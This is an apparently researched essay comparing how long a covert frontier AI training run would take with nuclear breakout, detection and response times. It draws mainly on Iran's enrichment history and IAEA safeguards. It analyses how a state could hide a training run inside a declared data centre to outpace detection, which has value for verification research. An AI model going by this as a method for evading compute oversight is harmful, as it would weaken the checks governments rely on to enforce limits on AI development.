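# Could a Secret AI Training Run Finish Before Anyone Could Stop It? Training Times Compared with Nuclear Breakout and Detection

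## What is being compared: the time to finish, the time to be found and the time to be stopped

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. For a frontier model, one near the limit of what current systems can do, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. If governments agreed to limit training runs, a state might see an advantage in carrying one out secretly, and other states would then have to discover it and stop it before it finished.

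Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons for decades. They have estimated how quickly a country could make the material for a bomb and asked whether anyone would notice in time. For Iran, American estimates of the time needed fell from at least a year under a 2015 agreement to probably less than a week by May 2025. A bomb programme and a frontier model both require a long period of building and buying specialised equipment, followed by a final stage that can be short. Several secret nuclear programmes eventually came to light, so the record also includes real dates.

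One limit of the comparison is that computer chips don't emit the kind of radiation that uranium and plutonium do. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that this radiation and the relative rarity of the two metals make them unusually easy to track.

### Four durations and a subtraction

Four lengths of time decide the race:

- *Preparation time* is the time a state spends acquiring equipment and building facilities before the final stage can begin.
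- *Final-stage time* runs from the decision to finish until the product exists. For AI it is the training run. For a bomb programme it is the making of enough material for one weapon.
- *Detection lag* runs from the start of the secret activity until a foreign government or inspectorate knows of it.
- *Response lag* runs from that discovery until a consequence that could halt or reverse the activity.

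The *warning margin* is the completion date minus the date on which an effective response lands. When a state hides everything from the first day of construction, the sum is:

margin = (preparation time + final-stage time) − (detection lag + response lag)

When the state prepares in the open and hides only the last step, preparation time drops out.

A hypothetical example shows how much that matters. Suppose foreign governments always need ten months to discover a secret activity and six more to stop it. In case A, a state starts building a hidden data centre on 1 January 2030, finishes it in eighteen months and then trains a model there for four months. In case B, the state already owns a data centre that everyone knows about, and on 1 January 2030 it secretly begins the same four-month training run there.

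| | Case A: hidden from the start | Case B: only the run is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Secret activity begins | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2030 |
| Training run begins | 1 July 2031 | 1 January 2030 |
| Training run ends | 1 November 2031 | 1 May 2030 |
| Others find out | 1 November 2030 | 1 November 2030 |
| Effective response lands | 1 May 2031 | 1 May 2031 |
| Warning margin | +6 months | −12 months |

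The detection lag is the same in both cases, but in case A the response arrives before training has started, while in case B the discovery comes six months after the model exists. Real detection lags would differ, since a construction project and a misused computer leave different traces. The response lag is the least dependable of the four numbers. A protest or sanction that leaves the programme running does not count as an effective response, so for some programmes the response lag never ends.

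### Making bomb material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share. The usual method, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), is to spin uranium gas at high speed in centrifuges. Uranium is typically enriched to less than 5% for power reactors and about 90% for weapons. Anything at 20% or above counts as highly enriched.

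Plutonium, the other bomb material, occurs in nature only in traces. It forms inside a reactor when the common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons. Someone then has to separate it chemically from the intensely radioactive used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

Breakout time is the time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decides to. It depends on the state's enrichment capacity, the size of its uranium stockpile, and how far that stockpile has already been enriched. Turning the material into a working bomb takes longer. Sneak-out means making the material at a secret site instead of racing at known ones.

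Published breakout figures can mislead about sneak-out. According to the Congressional Research Service, the one-year estimate for Iran covered only declared plants, although the US government had judged that Iran was more likely to use covert ones. A State Department official told the Service that the breakout concept was "a useful metric" for quantifying negotiating goals, which is a more modest use than forecasting how a country would get a bomb.

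A new technology can change several of these durations at once. Marvin Miller, whose analysis Cochran (2005) quotes in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compared centrifuges with gaseous diffusion, an older enrichment method. After a change of settings, a diffusion plant takes months to reach full production, while a centrifuge plant takes hours. Centrifuge plants also use far less energy and floor space, so they are harder for outsiders to find. Centrifuges therefore shortened the final stage and probably lengthened the detection lag.

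### A training run in the same terms

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, it takes. Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A processor twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

The length of a run then follows from a division:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice)

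More chips shorten a training run, just as more centrifuges shorten nuclear breakout. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and would finish an illustrative run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. A quarter as many chips would take about 116 days.

Physics largely fixes how much plutonium a given bomb design needs, but better algorithms keep lowering the FLOP needed to train an AI to a given level of ability. Scher and Thiergart (2024) list this among the core difficulties of checking any agreement in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The length of a training run also excludes the experiments that come before it, which may take longer than the run itself for a state that starts behind.

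### What counts as "in time" for nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and audits their material, a system called safeguards. Its stated objective is the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful use. The agency had to define "timely" and "significant" with numbers. Cochran, a nuclear specialist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, traces those numbers to estimates that an advisory panel submitted to the agency in 1977. The panel offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them as such.

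A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%, which needs further work. These amounts allow for losses in processing. Cochran and his colleagues thought the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. A smaller quantity could shorten some of the times that follow.

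Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. As a worst case, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built every facility, tested every process and made all the non-nuclear components. Conversion time excludes transport and final assembly. The agency used these times to set goals for how quickly its inspectors should detect a diversion, and it listed those goals in the 2001 edition of its glossary.

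| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

Longer goals could apply in countries where the agency had concluded that nothing was undeclared. In the 2022 edition, the agency describes detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward bomb material, and it tailors its approach to each country.

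With these numbers, the warning margin can be zero or negative even when inspectors meet their detection goal. A state that takes plutonium metal on day 0 could have finished parts by day 10, but inspectors meet their goal if they notice by day 30. Detection on day 30 would leave a margin of minus 20 days. For used fuel and low-enriched uranium, detection on the last permitted day leaves a margin of zero at best. None of these margins includes time to respond.

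Cochran made much the same complaint. He thought the 7–10 days realistic, since he reckoned Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, and so a one-month goal puzzled him. He also thought a month far too short for diplomacy, and too short even for the agency's staff to report to its governing board and the board to the UN Security Council. The goal is only an outer limit, and inspectors may notice much sooner. The risk of early discovery is also supposed to deter a state from trying. But the IAEA's standard covers only the detection lag, not the response lag.

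### "Timely warning" in American policy

American policy has long tried to account for the time needed to respond as well. In 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed putting atomic energy under international ownership. The plan relied partly on the idea that if a country seized the internationally owned plants on its soil, other countries would have an unmistakable warning and be able to respond.

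A group of Manhattan Project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, soon added a caution, which the State Department (1946) released that April. It concerned "denaturing", which means mixing another isotope into bomb material to spoil it. Reversing this would take special separation plants, and building them and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plants already existed, it would take only some months. The scientists wrote that nobody should count on having as much as a year unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

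Congress made the idea law in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, *Public Law 95-242* (1978). Other countries needed American consent to reprocess fuel that the United States had supplied. When officials judged the proliferation risk of certain requests, they had to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of any diversion, well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. An earlier House version would have made timely warning a strict condition. The executive branch objected that a strict reading could rule out every form of fuel processing, and Congress settled for making timely warning the most important of several factors.

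Leonard Weiss, a Senate staff member, turned the phrase into a calculation. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, set it out in a 1988 legal decision, *B-219816*. Warning time is conversion time minus detection time. Reaction time is the time needed for a diplomatic response that prevents the bomb. A warning is timely when warning time exceeds reaction time. Warning time minus reaction time is the warning margin, with conversion as the final stage.

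The dispute was over detection time. Weiss wanted an essentially technical test. The executive branch argued that with some countries, particularly those posing little inherent risk, American intelligence would learn of a planned diversion before it happened, making the detection lag negative. The GAO allowed officials to count such intelligence but held that they still had to make a technical estimate of conversion time. It found no sign of one in the Energy Department's reports to Congress on two plutonium transfers, to Japan and Switzerland.

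The test still weakened in practice. In *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, Greenberg (2019), a critic of the policy, traces the change from 1981, when the Reagan administration began to move away from case-by-case review, to 1996, when an agreement with the European Atomic Energy Community gave consent thirty years in advance. He quotes the GAO's objection to a similar agreement with Japan, that nobody could say with confidence that warning would stay timely over thirty years of changing technology and politics. That objection would be stronger for AI, because the time needed to finish a training run can change within a year or two.

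AI has no counterpart to either standard. No body appears to have set a time within which a forbidden training run should be detected, and there is no international inspectorate to hold to such a deadline. The nearest equivalents concern quantity. Regulators use thresholds of total training computation, as in the European Union's AI Act, which resemble a significant quantity but set no deadline for detection. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre's operator might show that too few of its chip-hours are unaccounted for to hide a large run.

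### Known facilities and hidden ones

A state can misuse a facility that others know about or build one in secret, and nuclear inspectors handle the two cases differently. At declared sites, Baker explains, they regularly measure material, check building layouts and maintain surveillance equipment. To find undeclared sites, they depend on tips from national intelligence agencies and their own more limited information. The early safeguards system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed hidden ones, although the weapons programmes concerned all became known or ended before they produced a bomb.

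Scher and Thiergart divide the AI problem the same way, into locating the world's AI chips and checking that chips in known places are not carrying out a large training run. For the first task, they prefer tracking chips through the supply chain, which involves few parties, to relying on spotting secret data centres. They expect the second task to be difficult, because it is hard to tell one kind of computation from another when the chips' owner is a well-resourced state trying to hide what it is running.

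## Iran's breakout time, from one year in 2015 to days in 2025

Iran enriched uranium for years at plants that foreign inspectors visited, so outsiders could calculate its breakout time from measured quantities. The 2015 figures in the table come from the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the nuclear deal that the United States and five other powers were negotiating with Iran. The Congressional Research Service collected the later official figures. The figure of zero comes from *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022). David Albright is a former nuclear inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group.

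| Date | Who made the estimate | Breakout time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015, before the deal | White House | 2–3 months | About 19,000 installed centrifuges and 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium |
| From 2016, under the deal | White House | At least 1 year | 5,060 first-generation centrifuges and 300 kg of 3.67% uranium, at declared plants only |
| March 2022 | State Department official | As little as 1 week | Further enrichment to weapons grade |
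| June 2022 | Albright and Burkhard | Zero | Uranium at 60% is already usable in a bomb |
| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably less than 1 week | Further enrichment to weapons grade |

### Why the negotiators wanted a year

In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2015), Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz explained that the American negotiators started from the breakout time they wanted and worked back to the limits on equipment. He called the one-year breakout time "an absolute, unshakeable requirement", although the negotiators could trade the size of the uranium stockpile against the number of centrifuges. He complained that Iranian officials quoted the centrifuge count without mentioning the limits on the stockpile and its enrichment.

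The negotiators chose a one-year breakout time to leave room for a response. The Congressional Research Service quotes Jon Wolfsthal, an Obama administration official, who wrote in 2022 that a year should give enough time "to generate an international response to any Iranian move to build weapons". Moniz said that a dispute over access to a suspicious site would end "way inside the year", and that no single country could block the return of sanctions. The IAEA's own detection goals, by contrast, don't allow for response time. The limits behind the one-year figure would have begun to expire in January 2026.

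### The arithmetic of enrichment

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The unit captures how much sorting of isotopes a plant has done, and it rests on a formula called the value function. If a fraction x of the uranium is uranium-235, its value per kilogram is:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises toward either extreme, because purer material takes more sorting. A plant splits its feed (F kilograms) into an enriched product (P) and leftover uranium, called tails (W). The work it has done is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

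SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

One significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, amounts to 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. To make it from natural uranium with tails of 0.3%, a plant needs about 6,060 kg of feed and about 5,360 separative work units, or SWU (49 + 34,828 − 29,517), and leaves about 6,035 kg of tails. With tails of 0.4%, it needs only about 4,700 SWU but more uranium. Roughly 5,000 SWU is a reasonable round figure.

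If the plant starts with uranium at 60% and leaves tails at 20%, it needs only 48.6 kg of feed, and the work is 48.8 + 17.3 − 3.9, or about 62 SWU.

Converting separative work into days requires knowing how much each centrifuge produces, which can be estimated from the White House's numbers. The 300 kg limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, so it allowed about 203 kg of uranium. If Iran had used all of that and made up the rest from natural uranium, one significant quantity would have taken about 4,400 SWU. To do that work in exactly a year, 5,060 centrifuges must each produce about 0.87 SWU a year, or about 12 SWU a day for the whole plant. This estimate is rough because the true output is higher if American analysts allowed time for setting up, and could be lower since they promised "at least" a year.

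At 12 SWU a day, the plant that the deal allowed would need the following times for one significant quantity:

| Starting material | Assumed tails | Uranium needed | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | about 440 days |
| 3.67%, the deal's limit | 0.7% | 840 kg | 1,460 SWU | about 120 days |
| 20% | 5% | 160 kg | 260 SWU | about 22 days |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | about 5 days |

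These times are for an ideal plant that needs no rearranging, so real breakout times would be longer. If each of the 19,000 centrifuges Iran had installed before the deal had the same output, breakout from low-enriched uranium would have taken about a month, but the White House said two to three months. Idle machines and set-up time could account for the difference.

Cutting the number of centrifuges to 5,060 would have secured a breakout time of only about four months if Iran had kept its large stock of low-enriched uranium. Most of the one-year breakout time came from limiting that stock to 300 kg. With enough uranium enriched to 60%, even the reduced plant could have finished in about five days, so the choice of centrifuge hardly matters by then.

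Most of the work of enrichment goes into removing the bulk of the uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 3.67% has about 26, and at 60% there is less than one. Going from 60% to weapons grade takes about 1% of the work of starting from natural uranium, so a state that has stockpiled 60% material has done nearly all the enrichment before it breaks out. Similarly, whoever holds a partly trained AI model needs to run only the remaining operations, so the length of a full training run would overstate the time left.

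### How a year became a week

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and from July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. Iran installed better centrifuges, learned from running them, and enriched uranium first to 20% and then to 60%. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that even a full return to the deal would no longer have restored a one-year breakout time.

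Inspectors still measured Iran's uranium, but they saw less of the rest of its nuclear program. Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment the IAEA had installed under it. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency could then no longer track how many centrifuges and key centrifuge parts Iran was making, and it will not be able to reconstruct that record.

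The estimates of a week and of zero, made within three months of each other in 2022, differ mainly because they used different enrichment levels. American officials estimated how long Iran would need to produce uranium enriched to about 90%. Albright and Burkhard thought 60% was enough for a nuclear explosive, and Iran already had 43.1 kg of uranium at that level, slightly more than one significant quantity. They estimated that Iran could enrich it to 90% within a few weeks using a few groups of its advanced centrifuges.

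They also estimated how quickly Iran could produce material for more bombs: a second bomb's worth within a month, a third after six weeks, a fourth after 2.75 months and a fifth after six months. The gaps widened because Iran would have used its most enriched uranium first and then had to enrich material from lower levels. Breakout time measures only the first bomb's worth, and by 2022 it was already too short to fall much further. Between June 2022 and June 2025 Iran's stock of 60% uranium grew about tenfold, which raised the number of bombs' worth it could produce quickly, but the official estimate of breakout time only went from "as little as one week" to "probably less than one week".

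The IAEA estimated what Iran had on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing, in the form of uranium hexafluoride:

| Enrichment | Uranium |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium had grown by 32.3 kg in about four weeks, to 440.9 kg. That is enough for nine significant quantities of 48.6 kg each. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, estimated it was enough for up to ten bombs. Iran also had more than 20,000 centrifuges in place, many of them more advanced than the deal allowed.

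With a breakout time under a week, Iran could have broken out between the monthly checks that the IAEA's guidelines call for. Inspectors visited some sites more often than that. They were at the Fordow plant on 10 June 2025 and at a pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. American and IAEA officials had said they were confident of detecting a breakout. But if detection had taken even two days, other governments would have had less than five days left to stop it.

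### From material to a weapon

At the end of that week Iran would have had a few dozen kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in gas form. It would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal and build a system of explosives to compress it evenly. According to the Congressional Research Service, IAEA evidence indicates that Iran did not have a viable weapon design or a suitable detonation system.

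In 2015 American intelligence agencies thought the weapon work would take a year. They assumed Iran could do it while enriching uranium, so the total was also about a year. In April 2022 a State Department official still estimated about a year, calling that Iran's fastest reasonable path. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but did not explain the change. Albright and Burkhard thought Iran could test a device underground or deploy a crude weapon within six months, but would need a year or two to put one on a missile.

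The most recent American figures come from anonymous officials. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reports that before the June 2025 strikes, US intelligence agencies believed Iran could probably make the material for a bomb and build it in three to six months. After the strikes, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, and it was unchanged in May 2026, after two more months of war.

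Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the 2025 strikes added three to nine months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence assessments of Iran's programme, was not surprised that the 2026 war had added nothing. American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, and as far as he knew Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs. The current estimate could be too short, because Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. Albright argued that their deaths made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended.

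After a one-week breakout, building a weapon would still take months. That delay offers some protection, but only if other countries can still find the material and the people working on it. Inspectors know where to look while the uranium is being enriched at a declared plant, but they may not once it has left. The time to make the material is therefore still the more cautious measure of the final stage, even though it is much shorter than the time to make a weapon.

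### The strikes and the loss of inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, the United States joined later, and the attacks continued until 24 June. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. According to Iran International, Albright's institute counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges knocked out and saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants.

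One day is an extremely short response lag, but it does not measure the time between discovering a breakout and stopping it. The board had found breaches of Iran's obligations, but nobody had announced that Iran was racing for a bomb, and a campaign on that scale must have taken far longer than a day to prepare. The formal procedure was much slower. Reporting the breach to the UN Security Council required a second board resolution, which the board passed only in September 2026, about fifteen months after the first (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Even then the Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto its decisions.

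The strikes lengthened the final stage and made it much harder to observe. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing started and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Iran terminated the agreement after a critical board resolution that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. From then on the IAEA relied largely on satellite images. On 27 February 2026 it reported regular activity that it couldn't explain at the bombed enrichment sites (Bloomberg Government, *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites*, 2026).

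Israel and the United States attacked again the following day. The new war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and lasted until a ceasefire in early April. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. It gave the two sides 60 days to reach a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions. Four days after the signing, the American government said that Iran had agreed to invite the inspectors back, according to Agence France-Presse's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026). The two sides missed the 17 August deadline for a final agreement, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

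It is unclear whether all this improved the warning margin. If the American estimates are right, Iran would now need several months longer to build a bomb than in early 2025. But in early 2025, an attempt to enrich the known stockpile at a known plant would probably have been detected within days or weeks, and there is now little basis for estimating how long detection would take.

### Where the 60% uranium is now

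The 440.9 kg figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the IAEA calculated the rest from how the plants had been running. Nobody outside Iran has publicly confirmed the amount or its location since then.

The IAEA believes that about half of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists Fordow and two underground sites at or near Natanz as other places where some may be buried. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in March 2026 that its enriched uranium was under the rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. American and Iranian officials said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

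By mid-November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites. The only Iranian facility they had visited since June 2025 was the Bushehr power station, which they inspected in September. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the United States was threatening to attack. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the 2025 bombing. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

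On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In early December Araghchi said Iran was still willing to negotiate if the United States was sincere, but was also ready for another war.

The missing stockpile still matters even though the plants are wrecked. At the output worked out above, about 860 first-generation centrifuges could do the last 62 SWU for one significant quantity in a month. That is about a sixth of the number the deal allowed, and the IAEA has had no continuous record of Iran's centrifuge production since it lost its monitoring equipment. The American estimate of nine months to a year presumably includes time to rebuild some enrichment capacity. If Iran already had a small working plant, it could produce the material much sooner, but it would still have to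 do the weapon work.

### Did the short breakout time matter?

Breakout time shaped policy. American negotiators built the 2015 deal around it, and preventing an Iranian bomb was one of the Trump administration's stated reasons for the 2026 war. This suggests that a short breakout time prompted other countries to act before Iran could finish one.

Iran's short breakout time does not explain the attack by itself. American officials were already talking about a breakout time of a week in March 2022, more than three years before the bombing began. Over those three years the stockpile grew and Iran's relations with the IAEA got worse, so the short breakout time may have been one of several conditions for the attack.

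The estimates may also have measured a capacity that Iran had not decided to use. In 2025 American intelligence agencies said publicly that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA had no information in June 2025 pointing to a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. By every published estimate, Iran had spent more than three years within a few weeks of having weapons-grade uranium, but there is no public evidence that it produced any.

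Iran may have held back because it expected inspectors to notice and Israel or the United States to attack, so its restraint does not prove peaceful intentions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Assessment Regarding the Nuclear Activity of the Islamic Republic of Iran* said in 2024 that Iran was not building a weapon but had done things that left it better placed to produce one. A country can shorten its breakout time to gain bargaining power or to keep its options open, and the enrichment looks much the same from outside whatever the reason.

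Both accounts fit the evidence, and both can be true. A breakout estimate doesn't measure how likely a state is to build a weapon. Governments that fear they could not respond within a week may attack before the state has decided to build one. Iran may also have become more likely to make that decision since the strikes. By July 2026 American intelligence agencies believed that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was more interested in acquiring a nuclear weapon than his father had been, according to a New York Times report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*.

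## Iran's hidden enrichment plants: Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan

American breakout estimates assumed that Iran would use plants inspectors already knew about. Two of those plants, Natanz and Fordow, were secret at first, and inspectors have never seen a third plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025. The dates below show how long discovery and response took in each case.

| | Natanz | Fordow | Isfahan |
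|---|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | 2000 or 2001 | Probably 2006 (Iran says 2008) | Unknown |
| Foreign intelligence first suspects something | About December 2001 | 2006 | Undisclosed |
| Public exposure | August 2002 | 25 September 2009 | 12 June 2025, by Iran itself |
| First machines running | Pilot plant due to start June 2003; 164 linked centrifuges by mid-2006 | By January 2012 | Unknown |
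| First serious consequence | Temporary suspension, October 2003; UN sanctions, 23 December 2006 | More UN sanctions, June 2010 | Bombing of the Isfahan site, June 2025; effect on the plant unknown |

### Natanz: four years from exposure to sanctions

Natanz has a pilot plant and a much larger underground plant. Construction began in 2000 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2003), an American research institute, or in 2001 according to Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes.

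American intelligence suspected a secret enrichment plant at Natanz before the public heard of it. According to Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, the journalist Mark Hibbs reported in December 2002 that American analysts had suspected the plant for about a year, based on satellite images and purchase records. He also reported that the United States had given the IAEA the plant's exact coordinates in mid-2002.

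A few weeks later, in August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced the site to the press. The group identified the location correctly but was wrong about the site's purpose. Many people believe that Israeli intelligence had given the exiles the evidence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?*. If so, the announcement partly made public what governments already knew.

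Iran officially told the IAEA about Natanz that September, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003). The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, planned to visit in October but did not get there until 21 February 2003 (IAEA, 2003). He found the work further along than the agency had realised. The pilot plant already held more than 100 centrifuges, the Arms Control Association reported, and Iran planned to start it in June and expand it to 1,000 machines by the end of the year. Iran planned to start installing centrifuges in the main plant in early 2005 and eventually to have more than 50,000 there.

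At the output calculated above, about 0.87 SWU per centrifuge a year, 1,000 centrifuges would need about six years to turn natural uranium into enough material for one bomb. A finished plant with 50,000 would need about six weeks. The project was therefore exposed while the dangerous part was still mostly under construction.

Building Natanz in secret may not have broken any rule. The older reporting rule, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) quotes, normally required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. For a June 2003 start, the deadline was about December 2002, and Iran had told the agency about the plant by September 2002. In February 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, which required it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. However, inspectors found that Iran had failed to report other nuclear material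 and activities, and in June 2003 the IAEA's board encouraged Iran not to put uranium into the pilot plant until it had resolved the inspectors' questions.

Iran made its first real concession in October 2003, fourteen months after the exposure, when it agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment temporarily. From that December it also allowed more intrusive inspections. It reversed both steps in early 2006.

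By mid-2006, four years after Natanz was exposed, Iran was running 164 linked centrifuges there and had stockpiled 118 tons of uranium hexafluoride at Isfahan, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The stockpile contained about 80 tons of uranium, enough raw material for roughly 13 bombs, but the 164 centrifuges would have needed more than 35 years to enrich enough of it for one.

On 31 July 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran continued, and on 23 December the Council unanimously imposed sanctions restricting Iran's nuclear trade, as the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) records. The Council promised to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment, and to end them if Iran met all its obligations, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council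 Sanctions Iran*.

UN sanctions did not stop the work, and Natanz went from harmless to dangerous while inspectors were watching. By September 2009 the plant had about 8,000 centrifuges, half of them enriching, and Iran had about 1,400 kg of low-enriched uranium, according to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). If Iran had used all 8,000 machines on that stock, it could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about two and a half months.

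The Council passed more resolutions in 2007, 2008 and 2010. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted the UN sanctions, but they came back into force on 28 September 2025, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran does not accept that they are valid.

### Fordow: why three governments kept a secret

Fordow lies inside a mountain near Qom. American officials said in the 2009 briefing that they had been looking for a second, secret plant because it was the obvious alternative to making weapons-grade uranium at Natanz, where inspectors would notice.

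They said Fordow would hold about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough for a bomb or two a year. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) calculated that, at the rate Iran's centrifuges were then working, 3,000 of them would need two years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The output figure used for Natanz gives about the same answer. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) reports a different explanation from Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who said Fordow was a small version of Natanz that would keep enrichment going if someone attacked Iran's nuclear sites.

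The two sides also disagree about when construction began. Salehi said his agency took over an old ammunition store in 2008 and started building then. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* puts the start between January 2006 and June 2007. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) reports that the IAEA saw signs of construction dating from 2002 to 2004, followed by a pause until 2006. The earlier work may have been on ordinary military tunnels that Iran later converted.

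The date construction began matters legally because Iran announced in March 2007 that it no longer accepted the stricter reporting rule. If Iran started building in 2008, it could argue that it did not have to report the plant yet. The IAEA held that Iran could not drop the rule on its own, so it had to report Fordow either way.

CIA director Leon Panetta said in *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* that the agency noticed unusual activity at the mountain in 2006, when Iran moved an anti-aircraft battery there. Satellite images then showed large-scale digging. Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* reports that Fordow was one of several suspicious sites at that stage, and that a British official compared the surveillance to staking out a building. American analysts became highly confident that it was an enrichment plant only in early 2009.

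One official at the briefing said the United States had had information about the plant's purpose "from the very beginning". That fits Panetta's account if the early information was suggestive but weak. The detection lag could therefore be less than a year or as much as three, depending on how sure a government must be before the plant counts as detected.

A reporter at the briefing asked why the governments had not spoken up years earlier, before the plant was nearly finished and harder to get rid of. The official answered that a half-built tunnel could have many uses, and that revealing it too soon would have been "a terrible mistake". The governments wanted to wait until the building could only be a centrifuge plant. Another official said they had learned that such intelligence had to be presented very credibly. American claims about Iraqi weapons had collapsed only a few years before,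 though neither official mentioned Iraq.

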